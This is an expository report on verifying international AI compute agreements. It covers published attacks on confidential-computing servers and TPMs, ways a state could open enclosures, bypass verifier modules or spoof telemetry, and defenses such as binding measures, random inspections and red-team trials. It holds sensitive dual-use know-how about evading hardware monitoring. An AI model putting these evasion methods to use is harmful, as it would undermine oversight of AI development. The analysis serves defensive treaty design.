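A threat model describes the attackers a product should withstand. Under the threat model in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential computing for server processors, the technology should protect a customer's program from other customers and from the cloud provider's own software. The customer still has to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys secret, and left no exploitable flaws in the firmware for the on-die security processor. The primer warns that someone with specialized equipment and physical possession of the running machine can break these protections.

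Intel makes a similar exception. It says the memory encryption in its servers gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, but does not stop the attacker from altering data or replaying old data. Intel says it stated this limit in 2021.

These exclusions are reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, where the customer mainly fears a dishonest administrator or another customer, and the cloud company guards the building. Under a treaty, the Prover employs the guards, has administrator access to every machine, and can take as much time as it needs. If it is a major power, it also has good laboratories.

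The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require accelerators to protect a model even when someone attacks the hardware physically. It would also require shielded racks and controlled entrances. These added measures help a data center's owner defend a model against thieves, but a treaty's Verifier cannot count on them when the owner is the attacker.

### Attacks on confidential-computing servers

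The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had used a device that cost about $50 to access memory that Intel's and AMD's confidential computing should have protected. The attack, called Battering RAM, targeted servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended physical attacks to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. They built the necessary equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put its cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel servers whose security status was fully up to date. With such a key, they could forge an attestation for a machine that had no protection. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

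CNAS had warned in 2024 about well-resourced attackers with physical access. The 2025 attacks were within reach of hobbyists.

Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's confidential computing without taking a key from the accelerator. They subverted the attestation of the server's main processor, which let them present an attestation from an accelerator in another computer as if it came from their own. They could then pass Nvidia's check while running workloads outside any protection. For a treaty, this means that a valid signature from a genuine H100 may not show anything about the workload the Verifier is checking. Something has to tie the signature to that workload, and the server's processor is a poor choice if its owner is the adversary.

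The $1,000 figure therefore applies to the server around the accelerator. An H100's own memory is harder to reach because it is inside the package. The attacks on servers also do not show how much it would cost to get a false record from a security block on the accelerator die.

The vendors did not promise fixes. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) placed such attacks outside the scope of Intel's protection. For the earlier attacks on DDR4 servers, Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public entry for a vulnerability, but it pointed to an optional mode on newer processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope.

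*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a change to the processor's circuits can fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not correct current processors with an update. They say the weakness arose when Intel moved to a weaker encryption method as it raised the limit on protected memory to one terabyte. An earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. This supports Aarne and Petrie's concern that commercial pressure leads vendors to compromise on security.

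Without a fix, the main advice is to keep attackers away from the hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centers are harder to attack. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the machines that check a developer's claims, because neither side should have both physical access and a reason to cheat. That could work for a small cluster that repeats parts of a training run, but not for 10,000 accelerators in the Prover's own data center.

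Some blockchain services resemble a treaty more closely, since strangers operate the hardware and attestation is supposed to make them trustworthy. According to an Ars Technica article that Wombatech (2025) reposted, the attacks undermined two such services, Secret Network and Crust, by letting untrusted users present attestations that the services would accept.

### Flaws that need no laboratory

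An owner may not have to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Milan generation of server processors that extracted the root secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. As the title suggests, a machine could then appear to have updated firmware but still be insecure. The secret is stored in fuses on the die, so a later update cannot simply replace it.

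The attack is relevant here because AMD's security processor is an on-die block. Like the security circuits in Nvidia's accelerators, it runs vendor-signed firmware and relies on a secret in fuses. The attack shows that an attacker can sometimes reach a fused secret without touching the silicon, though it does not show that Nvidia's circuits have the same flaw.

Vendors can fix many other flaws. For example, heise online's *AI platforms* reported a vulnerability in the recovery mode of Jetson and IGX Orin, two Nvidia products for smaller AI systems. Exploiting it required physical access, and Nvidia released updates that fixed it. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to research showing that a malicious cloud host could infer a customer's data, and said that customers could prevent this type of leak by writing their software differently. Under a treaty, that remedy works only if the Prover installs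 the safer software and the Verifier can confirm that it has.

Baker and colleagues compared verification methods using published research and 18 expert interviews. They conclude that on-chip security features face "severe security challenges". They are also cautious about separate devices, and list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems. Both assessments are expert judgments, not measurements of how often either placement fails.

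### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The conductive mesh in an enclosure's walls is a continuous pattern of fine wires. An attacker may try to reach through it without changing its resistance or capacitance enough to trigger the alarm.

Measuring a security mesh more precisely makes it harder to get past undetected. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a circuit that sends short electrical pulses through a mesh and records the echoes, which form a fingerprint that depends on the whole length of the wires. The prototype used components worth less than €10, worked with ordinary circuit-board material, and caught every attack in tests of several advanced types. The low cost is encouraging, but the work covers a mesh and its sensor, not a finished enclosure around an accelerator.

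If the enclosure instead derives a key from the properties of its wall, an attacker has no stored key to read while the device is switched off. But the key passes through the chip's circuits whenever the device uses it, and an attacker could try to read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that an attacker would have to destroy the wall before reaching those circuits.

They also see a problem with using such a key to disable accelerators. The accelerators would need firmware that only the key can decrypt. If one of the manufacturer's employees leaked the decrypted firmware, an owner could open all its enclosures and still use the accelerators.

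Radio sensing protects the space inside an enclosure. A transmitter sends radio waves through the interior, and a receiver records how they reflect. If someone inserts a probe or moves a component, the reflections change. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) proposed this for whole computers, partly because intelligence agencies can intercept equipment in transit and alter it without the buyer noticing. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of its prototype used only metallic probes.

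Moving fans also make radio sensing difficult inside a server. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) added a panel that changes how it reflects the radio waves. In experiments, this made the system less sensitive to fan movement and cut the bandwidth it needed from several gigahertz to as little as 20 megahertz. It also made the system harder to fool by manipulating the radio signals.

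Seals are a much simpler form of tamper evidence, but their record against skilled attackers is poor. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 types of security seal and found cheap, low-technology ways to open every one and then restore or replace it without leaving signs that the usual inspection would find. Johnston argued that better training and inspection procedures could make even simple seals more useful.

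Petrie and Aarne still consider seals and cameras a practical option, because an owner would struggle to defeat thousands of seals in a data center unnoticed. They also suggest combining several kinds of protection, so that an attacker who can copy a seal would still have to get past a mesh and cameras whose recordings the Verifier can check.

### Certified devices and untested accelerators

The best-tested enclosures protect cryptographic coprocessors, small devices that banks and governments use to store keys. The current US standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3. At level 4, the highest, a laboratory checks that the device detects attempts to get through its enclosure from any direction and erases its unprotected keys. The device must also withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages, and deliberate attempts to cause faults.

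In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the maximum rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them, but neither company had published much about its defenses.

In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed that an insider could extract the keys from an older IBM coprocessor, the IBM 4758, through a flaw in IBM's key-management software. The 4758 had the highest rating under an earlier version of the standard, and its physical enclosure did not fail. A flaw in a guarantee processor's software could expose it in the same way, however strong its enclosure, because it has to accept messages and updates from outside.

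A level 4 certificate also covers less than a treaty would require. Erasing keys is enough for a coprocessor, whose purpose is to protect them, but it isn't enough to uphold a promise about how an accelerator will be used. An accelerator's enclosure also has to let out far more heat and carry far more data than a coprocessor's.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) noted that existing protections had not been extensively tested with the high-performance chips used for AI training.

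At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build the missing product, an enclosure for AI hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite Jonathan Happel's 2026 website for the company. A recruitment post by Jonathan H on LessWrong claims that the product prevents even nanometer-scale changes to AI chips. This claim comes from the company, not from an independent attack on the product.

There is good reason to want such a result before relying on the claim. The University of Cambridge's *TAMPER Laboratory*, which studies attacks on hardware, says vendors have often made unjustified claims about tamper resistance, and that customers found these claims hard to evaluate because so little information about attacks was public. Petrie and Aarne themselves think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost of defeating each additional one.

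### How far one success spreads

The effort needed to attack each additional unit matters a great deal because a large violation needs many accelerators. A flaw in a die's design exists in every unit. If the owner can exploit it with software, as in the attack on AMD's Milan processors, attacking the thousandth unit may take little more than running a program. With enclosures, someone normally has to cut, open or deceive each unit.

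Suppose a state has learned to open and reclose an enclosure without leaving visible signs, and a team needs one day for each enclosure. Ten teams would need 100 days to reach 1,000 accelerators if each enclosure held only one. If the accelerators were in rack-sized enclosures of 72, the teams would have to open only 14 enclosures, which would take two days.

| Failure | Accelerators exposed | Possible remedy |
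|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the firmware | Every unit with that version | An update, if the required parties approve it |
| Flaw in the die's circuits | Every unit of that design | Often new chips |
| Key stolen from one chip | One declared unit, if the Verifier checks keys individually | Stop accepting the key |
| One enclosure opened | All the accelerators inside | Replace the sealed unit |
| Method for opening enclosures unnoticed | Potentially every unit, with further work on each enclosure | A new enclosure or better inspections |
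| Leak of firmware that an enclosure key protects | Every accelerator that can run it | Possibly none for existing units |

The Verifier can limit the damage from a stolen key. Chuang and colleagues could use one extracted key to sign false statements for any number of machines, because the services they attacked accepted any genuine key. A treaty's Verifier would instead have a list of 10,000 keys and expect each to account for one accelerator. An owner hiding the work of 1,000 accelerators would then have to extract 1,000 keys, or find a flaw that makes extraction unnecessary.

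The enclosure has shared weaknesses too. Every unit may use the same sensors and code, so a flaw in either could let an attacker switch off the alarm in all of them. Ansari considers a guarantee processor in an enclosure easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across a die, but notes that the processor creates a single point of failure.

The two kinds of protection can also support each other. An enclosure around the whole server would put its memory behind the mesh, so the owner would have to defeat the enclosure before trying a $1,000 attack on the memory. If the owner succeeded, per-chip keys on the accelerator dies could still force them to repeat the work for each unit.

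### Inspecting 300 units out of 100,000

Inspections make unit-by-unit attacks risky for the owner. Suppose the owner has altered 1 percent of 100,000 sealed accelerators, or 1,000 units. At a third of the H100's peak rate, those units could perform 10^25 eight-bit operations in about 175 days. With 16-bit arithmetic, which runs about half as fast, they would need roughly 350 days. An agreement with a limit of 10^25 operations would therefore need inspections that can detect alterations on this scale.

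The sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered unit depends mainly on the proportion of altered units, so it is still about 300, as it was for 10,000 accelerators. (The probability that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent.)

This assumes that an examination always recognizes tampering. If it does so only half the time, each randomly chosen unit has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to a discovery:

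| Chance of recognizing an altered unit | Chance of at least one discovery in 300 examinations | Examinations needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 50 percent | 78 percent | About 600 |
| 10 percent | 26 percent | About 3,000 |

Inspecting a larger sample can make up for inspectors who miss some signs of tampering by chance, but not for an attack that leaves no sign they can recognize. Inspectors would then find nothing even if they examined all 100,000 units. Johnston's results suggest that this is a realistic danger for simple seals.

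If inspectors wrongly identify 1 percent of untouched units as altered, they will raise about three false alarms in a sample of 300. The parties would therefore need a second, more thorough examination before treating a finding as a violation.

Larger enclosures also change the calculation. The 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,390 racks of 72, and the owner could obtain 1,000 accelerators by opening 14 racks. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one opened rack, inspectors would have to examine about 270 racks, nearly a fifth of the total.

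Random inspections are less useful for an on-die block. Inspectors could look for an opened package, but a software attack leaves the package intact, and an owner can detach a device from a server's memory before the inspectors arrive. To confirm that the circuits were unaltered, inspectors would normally have to destroy the accelerator.

### A test of both placements

Baker and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which friendly attackers try to defeat a system before an enemy does. They suggest that this could be done by companies, by intelligence agencies or through a contest run by the US standards agency NIST. To compare the placements, the same team should attack two sets of one accelerator model, one with a security block on the die and the other with a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. The accelerators should run real training workloads with normal cooling and network connections.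 The attackers should get everything a state would have, including administrator access, design documents and spare units to destroy while they learn.

They would succeed against either set if they ran a prohibited workload and still obtained a signed record of compliance. Against enclosures meant to prevent future violations, they would also succeed by removing a working accelerator. The organizers should record the time and money needed for the first success and each later one, because Petrie and Aarne could not estimate the cost of repeating an attack.

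A blind trial could measure how well inspectors recognize tampering. Attackers would open and reclose 30 enclosures, and the organizers would mix them with untouched ones. If the inspectors identified all 30, the organizers could be 95 percent confident that inspectors miss fewer than about one in ten enclosures opened by that method. The untouched enclosures would show how often inspectors raise false alarms.

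A successful attack would immediately reveal a weakness, but a failed one would be harder to interpret, because a state that knew a better method would have a strong reason to withhold it. If the state used that method in the trial, the designers would fix the weakness before the agreement took effect. Each state would therefore want its own experts among the attackers, and new trials whenever the hardware changed.

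## Keeping an accelerator from running without its verifier

A guarantee processor that withstands every attack in such a trial is still of no use if the owner can run the accelerator without it. Designers have to deal with this problem, called bypass, separately from attacks that break the verifier by extracting its keys or making it sign something false. An attacker can bypass the verifier without tampering with it, by using computing power it does not cover. A stronger enclosure does not help if 1,000 accelerators leave the supply chain before anyone fits their modules.

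### Three forms of bypass

The accelerator may never have had a working verifier. With a separate module, this happens if someone diverts the accelerator before assembly. An on-die block is there from the start, but it can be inactive. For example, the operator can leave the H100's confidential computing mode off.

An agreement that relied on an on-die block would therefore have to ensure that the accelerator cannot run when the block is off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design in which each block's usage allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the accelerator cannot work without a license.

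The owner might also remove a verifier. They can pull a plug-in card out of its slot, but they have to open the enclosure to remove a module inside one. Removing an on-die block would require editing the chip's circuits, and the features on advanced AI chips are too small for most common focused-ion-beam tools to resolve.

Finally, the verifier may be in place and working while data travels over a link it does not observe. An interlock in the NICs records traffic to the wider network but not NVLink traffic. Suppose an agreement limits clusters to 72 accelerators, and an owner connects the NVLink switches of two racks. The interlocks would still report two clusters of 72. Petrie and Aarne list such bridges between supposedly separate clusters among the likely attacks. To prevent this attack, the enclosure would have to cover the spare connectors, or the accelerators would have to encrypt every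 link by default.

Capturing traffic at the edge of the cluster also helps, because the wiring inside then matters less. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that does this with both active and passive taps. An undeclared cable out of the cluster would bypass the gateway.

An owner could also get around security blocks on the die by rewriting a workload to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every computing and routing path. The vendor would have to show auditors the whole layout, which it would be very reluctant to share with a rival state.

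| Placement | No working verifier from the start | Removal | Unobserved route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | The block is in every die but may be off | Requires editing the circuits | Circuits that no block controls |
| Security chiplet | The packaging house could leave it out | Requires opening the package | A second connection in the interposer |
| Separate module that takes readings | Someone could divert the accelerator before assembly | Requires unplugging it or opening the enclosure | Any activity outside its readings |
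| Separate module with an interlock | Someone could divert the accelerator before assembly | Requires opening the enclosure and building a new data path | Any link that does not pass through the interlock |

### The same choice in personal computers

PC makers have already had to choose between a separate security chip and an integrated one. A trusted platform module (TPM) stores keys and records measurements of the software that starts a computer. The original version is a separate chip on the motherboard, but Intel and AMD later offered TPMs that run as firmware on a security processor inside the main processor. In November 2020, Microsoft announced Pluton, a security processor that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm would build into their own chips.

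The link to the separate chip was a weak point. In the default setup of BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, the TPM checks the startup measurements and then sends the disk key to the main processor. The key crosses the motherboard unencrypted, so an attacker can read it without breaking the TPM. In 2019, the security researcher Denis Andzakovic read it from the wires with an inexpensive programmable chip. In 2024, a researcher who publishes as stacksmashing did the same on a laptop in 43 seconds, with a device costing less than $10.

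Microsoft gave this type of attack as a reason for Pluton. It said attackers with physical access had begun to target the channel between the processor and the TPM, and that building the security functions into the processor would remove that channel. Microsoft also wanted to deliver security firmware updates through Windows Update, because customers were getting them from many different sources.

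A separate verification module's link to the accelerator needs as much protection as the module itself. Moving the module onto the die can protect the link, but so can encryption. The current TPM standard supports encrypted sessions, and a startup PIN stops the TPM from releasing the disk key automatically. BitLocker's default setup used neither. Unlike an ordinary laptop case, a sealed enclosure around both chips would also keep an attacker away from the wires.

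Integration did not end physical attacks either. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets of the firmware TPM in AMD processors by disturbing their supply voltage. Integration also did not guarantee that anyone would use the new hardware. Lenovo shipped its first ThinkPads with Pluton in 2022 but left it off by default. Pluton also requires customers to trust Microsoft and the processor's maker, which most Windows users already do but a rival state would not.

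More fundamentally, a PC still works after someone removes its TPM, although it loses the keys to its encrypted disk. Losing the keys is enough to thwart a thief who wants the data, but not the owner of an accelerator, who wants to run computations and can load the data again. An agreement may therefore need to require that the accelerator cannot compute without the verifier.

### Tying the accelerator to its verifier

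Binding measures make an accelerator unusable, or visibly altered, once someone separates it from its verifier. Five have received attention, and they differ in how much help they need from the vendor:

| Measure | Could it be added to existing accelerators? | Does it need the vendor? | What would defeat it at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic pairing | Possibly, through new firmware | Yes | Vendor-signed firmware that skips the check |
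| Firmware or calibration data that only the module releases | Only if the accelerator rejects its old firmware | Yes | A decrypted copy of the firmware, or the calibration procedure |
| Keys lost when someone opens the enclosure | Yes | Only if the accelerator must need the keys to run | Copies of the keys kept at the factory |
| Electrical disablement | Yes, with capacitors | Not necessarily | A repeatable way to prevent the discharge |
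| One-time circuit elements in the die | No | Yes | A repeatable way to block the programming voltage |

To pair the two, the factory could store the module's public key permanently in the accelerator. At startup, the accelerator would send the module a random number to sign and start work only if the signature is valid. Existing accelerators may be able to do something similar. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that they could support offline licensing within a year if they check their firmware, reject older versions and have secure permanent memory. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three features. Firmware that can wait for a regulator's license could presumably wait for a module's signature instead. However, Petrie warns that the system would be open to physical attack without hardware changes.

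Pairing proves only that the module is responding. An owner could move the module to the end of a long cable, where it would keep signing random numbers without observing any of the workload. Designers would need to combine pairing with an interlock or an enclosure that keeps the module in place.

The module could instead hold something the accelerator needs to work. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypted firmware or "tuned coefficients", the calibration values for a particular accelerator. Calibration values may be safer. Leaked decrypted firmware would unlock the whole fleet, but if the calibration values differ from chip to chip, a leaked set would unlock only one accelerator. The owner would need the vendor's calibration procedure to unlock the rest.

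An enclosure that destroys its keys when someone opens it is easier to add, but the accelerators can still compute in clusters of their own afterward unless they need those keys to decrypt their firmware or calibration data.

Electrical disablement destroys part of the accelerator. In one version, large capacitors charge during normal operation and discharge into critical components when sensors detect tampering. This needs only simple extra circuits and no change to the die. A more experimental version would put nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures, on the chip's surface and ignite it with an electrical pulse. As a stopgap, Petrie and colleagues suggest wiping the memory that holds the startup code, though an owner with a copy might be able to restore it.

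The die could also contain thousands or millions of antifuses, which form a permanent connection when they receive a high voltage. The vendor would design the accelerator to work only with a particular pattern of connections, and the tamper response would ruin the pattern. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective. However, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that writing antifuses can depend on a high-voltage source outside the security block, and an attacker might disable that source first.

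Capacitors and antifuses protect the agreement only if a sensor detects the attack in time and the response has power. Inspectors would have to test this by destroying working units. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a small sample of finished devices extensively, perhaps one in 1,000, including checking whether the self-disablement mechanism triggers. If 1,000 devices had a faulty mechanism, sampling at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them.

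Pairing and licensing avoid this dependence on sensors because the accelerator does not run until it receives a valid message. Cutting wires or draining a battery therefore does not help an attacker. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location.

The weak point of licensing is the authority's private key. A thief with this key could issue unlimited licenses, so the paper proposes requiring several parties to cooperate to use it and giving different batches of chips different keys. The batches would have to be fairly small, because the paper's main aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and if one key covered 10,000 chips, a single theft would make that possible.

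### Accounting for missing modules

A Verifier can also look for accelerators that are missing their modules, without disabling anything. This starts with a register of each accelerator's serial number, module, owner and location. Aarne and Petrie propose also registering data centers, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, and inspecting a random selection of each. Inspectors who found an accelerator without its module, or could not find a registered accelerator, would ask the owner to explain.

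Ansari mentions a proposal to keep such a register on a blockchain, which would make it hard to change old entries unnoticed. A blockchain would not reveal an accelerator that the factory never entered, and finding those requires oversight of production.

Between inspections, each device could send a regular "all OK" signal, and the Verifier could investigate any device that stopped sending it. Each signal would need a fresh signature, or an owner could replay old ones. The signals would also have to come from a module in an intact enclosure, since a module detached from its accelerator could keep sending them.

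Ordinary faults would cause many false alarms. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Most of the unexpected ones came from hardware problems. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 accelerators would have about five interruptions a day. Many of these would not silence a module, but an owner could hide some tampering among them. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction and having each device record when it was off, so that inspectors can ask why.

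The hardest case is the "missing chips problem". A government could say that thieves took 500 accelerators, and the register would show that 500 were missing but not whether the government was lying. If those accelerators needed licenses to run, the parties could refuse to renew the licenses. This would restore some confidence, though it wouldn't establish what happened to the chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would at first rely mainly on accounting for chips. The agreement would locate existing chips, track new ones from production and give inspectors continuing physical access. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Running at a third of their peak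 rate, 16 H100s would need about three years to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations for a training run. A few missing accelerators would therefore matter little, provided that nobody could combine them with many others.

Accounting can also start sooner than most binding measures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be in place in about a year, covering the location, users and uses of exported chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. The checks are for American export controls, but the paper suggests they could also help monitor an international agreement.

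### Knowing about a violation and preventing one

Accounting and a tamper-evident enclosure are together enough for verification. The Verifier has to notice in time when an accelerator has lost its module and treat that accelerator's work as undeclared, but it doesn't have to stop the accelerator from running.

If one state openly abandons an agreement, the time the other has to respond depends on how many accelerators the first state uses. Suppose the first state starts a prohibited run that takes 10,000 H100s about two and a half weeks. If each module sends a daily signal, the other state would have more than two weeks to respond. With 100,000 H100s, the run would take less than two days, and the warning would be of little use unless the other state had already prepared its response.

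A guarantee about an accelerator's future use requires binding it to its verifier, and the five binding measures differ in strength. Lost keys alone are not enough, and firmware pairing is weak against a state that can physically attack the chip. Electrical disablement, antifuses and security blocks throughout the die come closer to providing that guarantee, though nobody has publicly shown that any of these three would stop a state.

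Binding an accelerator more strongly to its verifier does not always make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie argue that if devices only verify, a state that discovers a violation can abandon the limits immediately, so the violator gains only a small lead. If devices also enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to unlock its accelerators may gain a larger lead, because its rival's accelerators remain locked.

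The one exception they see is that verification alone would be dangerous if a brief violation could give a state a decisive advantage. In April 2025, they thought the state would have to act decisively within hours, assuming nearly real-time verification, and they did not find this particularly plausible.

### Sabotage and coercion

Any mechanism that can stop an accelerator could be used against its owner. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a backdoor that shuts down its rival's accelerators on a signal or at a set time. It could also introduce small, unpredictable errors that slow the rival's research, much as the Stuxnet malware secretly disrupted Iranian centrifuges. Licensing adds the risk that someone destroys every copy of the authority's keys, which would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them.

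Some of these risks have practical remedies. The authority could keep encrypted copies of its keys in several countries. Licenses could last for days, giving operators time to restore a broken connection. An expired license could reduce an accelerator's capacity instead of stopping it, an option that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions. The main safeguard for the tamper response is still to keep its circuits separate from the guarantee processor.

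Coercion is harder to prevent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an accelerator could accept a license from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to refuse before it stopped. In an agreement between only two rivals, no choice of who must sign the license prevents both coercion and cheating. If either state's signature were enough, State B could license its own accelerators for a prohibited training run, and requiring both signatures would let State A shut those accelerators down by refusing to sign.

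The fallback mode suggested for disputes over firmware updates would also limit the damage from coercion. It could always allow certain approved workloads as well as small ones, such as answering users' questions with a model the parties consider safe. State A could then block State B's large training runs but not cut off the AI services that State B's hospitals and companies already use.

Some states may want to be able to disable each other's accelerators. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which two blocs can each disable much of the other's computing power. They expect that the blocs would rarely do so, but that a state behind in AI could use the threat to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

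A state that finds this unacceptable could agree to verification without enforcement. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and Petrie and colleagues argue that devices without enforcement functions would give governments no new power to coerce. The owner would know the content of each request and could refuse to answer. A refusal would give the other state grounds for suspicion but no way to stop the accelerators.

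## What each placement can see of the workload

A device that can verify but not enforce is only as useful as the evidence it collects. Petrie and Aarne list five main sources of evidence about an accelerator's work. The verifier's position determines which of these it can read directly and which it must request from the accelerator.

| Evidence | What it can show | Which placement can obtain it | Could an uncooperative accelerator falsify it? |
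|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Weights, model architecture and intermediate results | On-die block or chiplet under the HBM directly, separate module through the server's connections | Yes, by answering a request with other data |
| Instructions | The operations that software asked for | On-die block, or an interlock that the instructions pass through | Yes, by carrying out something else |
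| Network traffic | Which accelerators exchanged data, when and how much | Interlock or NIC, and an on-die block for its own links | It cannot hide traffic from an interlock but can disguise the content |
| Performance counters | Operations, memory accesses and use of links | On-die block directly, the others only through the accelerator | Yes, through altered firmware |
| Power draw | The level and rhythm of activity | Any placement with its own sensor | It cannot change an outside reading but can reshape the workload |

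Petrie and Aarne recommend combining sources, because an attacker would then have to keep several false readings consistent. If the counters show an idle accelerator while an outside meter shows full power, the Verifier knows that something is wrong.

### The view from the die and from the network

A security block on the die can observe the most of the workload because some data never leave the die. It can detect an instruction arriving, monitor the circuits that execute it, and read the result before anything outside the die can change that result. A chiplet under the memory cannot observe the small results that stay on the die, and a separate module can observe even less.

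Even a placement with a full view of the workload can receive false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that software under the owner's control could report made-up readings or replay readings from a permitted workload while a hidden one runs. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, would require a tamper-resistant path from the counters to the monitoring program, signed readings that an owner cannot replay, and secure boot for the program itself.

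A module in the NIC can record how accelerators work together across servers, for example that 1,000 of them exchange large blocks of data every second, a pattern typical of a shared training run. But an H100's route to the wider network carries only about 4 percent as much data per second as its memory does. The module has to infer the rest, including how many operations each accelerator performed between two exchanges. Baker and colleagues list a harder version as an open problem, asking how a Verifier given all the data and instructions that pass between a cluster's accelerators can confirm that the cluster ran only the declared workload.

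### Declaring and rechecking each operation

The declare-and-recheck method that Petrie and Aarne favor reduces the need for inference. In more detail, it would run as follows:

1. Software on the server or the accelerator declares an operation, such as multiplying the numbers in memory blocks X and Y and storing the result in block Z.
2. The guarantee processor adds the operation to a compute graph, a record of which operation produced each block of data and from which inputs.
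3. Once the accelerator has finished, the guarantee processor reads a random part of Z and the inputs behind it, repeats the calculation and compares the results.
4. If the accelerator sends Z elsewhere, the interlocks at both ends confirm that the same data left and arrived.
5. At intervals, the guarantee processors check the accumulated graph against the agreement's rules.

A developer could instead declare the whole computation in advance, which would let the guarantee processor reject a prohibited workload before it starts. This suits a model that performs the same steps for every input, but not a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses the parts of the network to use as each input arrives. Also, no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Recording operations as they happen avoids both problems.

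Rechecking about half a percent of a Blackwell chip's work takes roughly 1/192 of its computing power. For a separate module, though, fetching the data may be harder than doing the arithmetic. Suppose an H100 multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of eight-bit numbers, which takes about 0.07 milliseconds at its peak rate. The result contains about 17 million numbers, so a module that checks one in 192 has to recompute about 87,000.

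If the module picks these numbers from all over the result, it needs almost every row and column of the inputs, or about 34 megabytes. Even at 128 gigabytes per second, reading them takes 0.26 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as the multiplication. If it rechecks one square block of the result instead, it needs only 2.4 megabytes, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds to read. The block catches errors scattered across the result just as well. But if an attacker confined 500 wrong numbers to one small square, a randomly placed block would include any of them less than 1 percent of the time. An on-die security block could avoid much of this trade-off by reading the inputs as the accelerator uses them.

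Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to develop a language for the declarations and a system to check them, and another four to build tools that translate existing accelerator code. Checking simple rules, such as a limit on operations, might take four more. Recognizing reinforcement learning or other specific methods would take at least ten.

A cruder alternative would let developers use the accelerators only through a software framework that cannot run prohibited workloads. This avoids false alarms, but developers would have to fit their work to the framework.

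### Counting operations across accelerators

A developer could claim that 80 percent of its accelerators serve customers and 20 percent train a model, when all of them are working on one large training run. It could also present successive stages of one run as unrelated projects. Petrie and Aarne's counting method is meant to expose both deceptions by following the data. For any result, it counts every operation that could have influenced that result, on any accelerator.

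Adding a third accelerator to the earlier two-accelerator example shows what happens when data arrive by two routes. The operator switches A, B and C off for long enough to clear their memory. Each interlock then creates a new session number and sets its count to zero. From then on, every message starts with a copy of the sender's log, and the recipient keeps the higher number for each accelerator.

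| Event | A's log afterward | B's log afterward | C's log afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B | A 2,000 | A 2,000 | Empty |
| B performs 1,000 and sends its result to A and C | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A performs 500 more and sends the result to C | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,500, B 1,000 |
| C performs 400 and exports the final result | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,500, B 1,000, C 400 |

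C's signed certificate correctly gives a total of 3,900 operations. When A's second message arrived, C replaced A's 2,000 with 2,500 instead of adding the two. B's log still correctly lists 2,000 for A, because A's last 500 operations have not influenced anything B holds.

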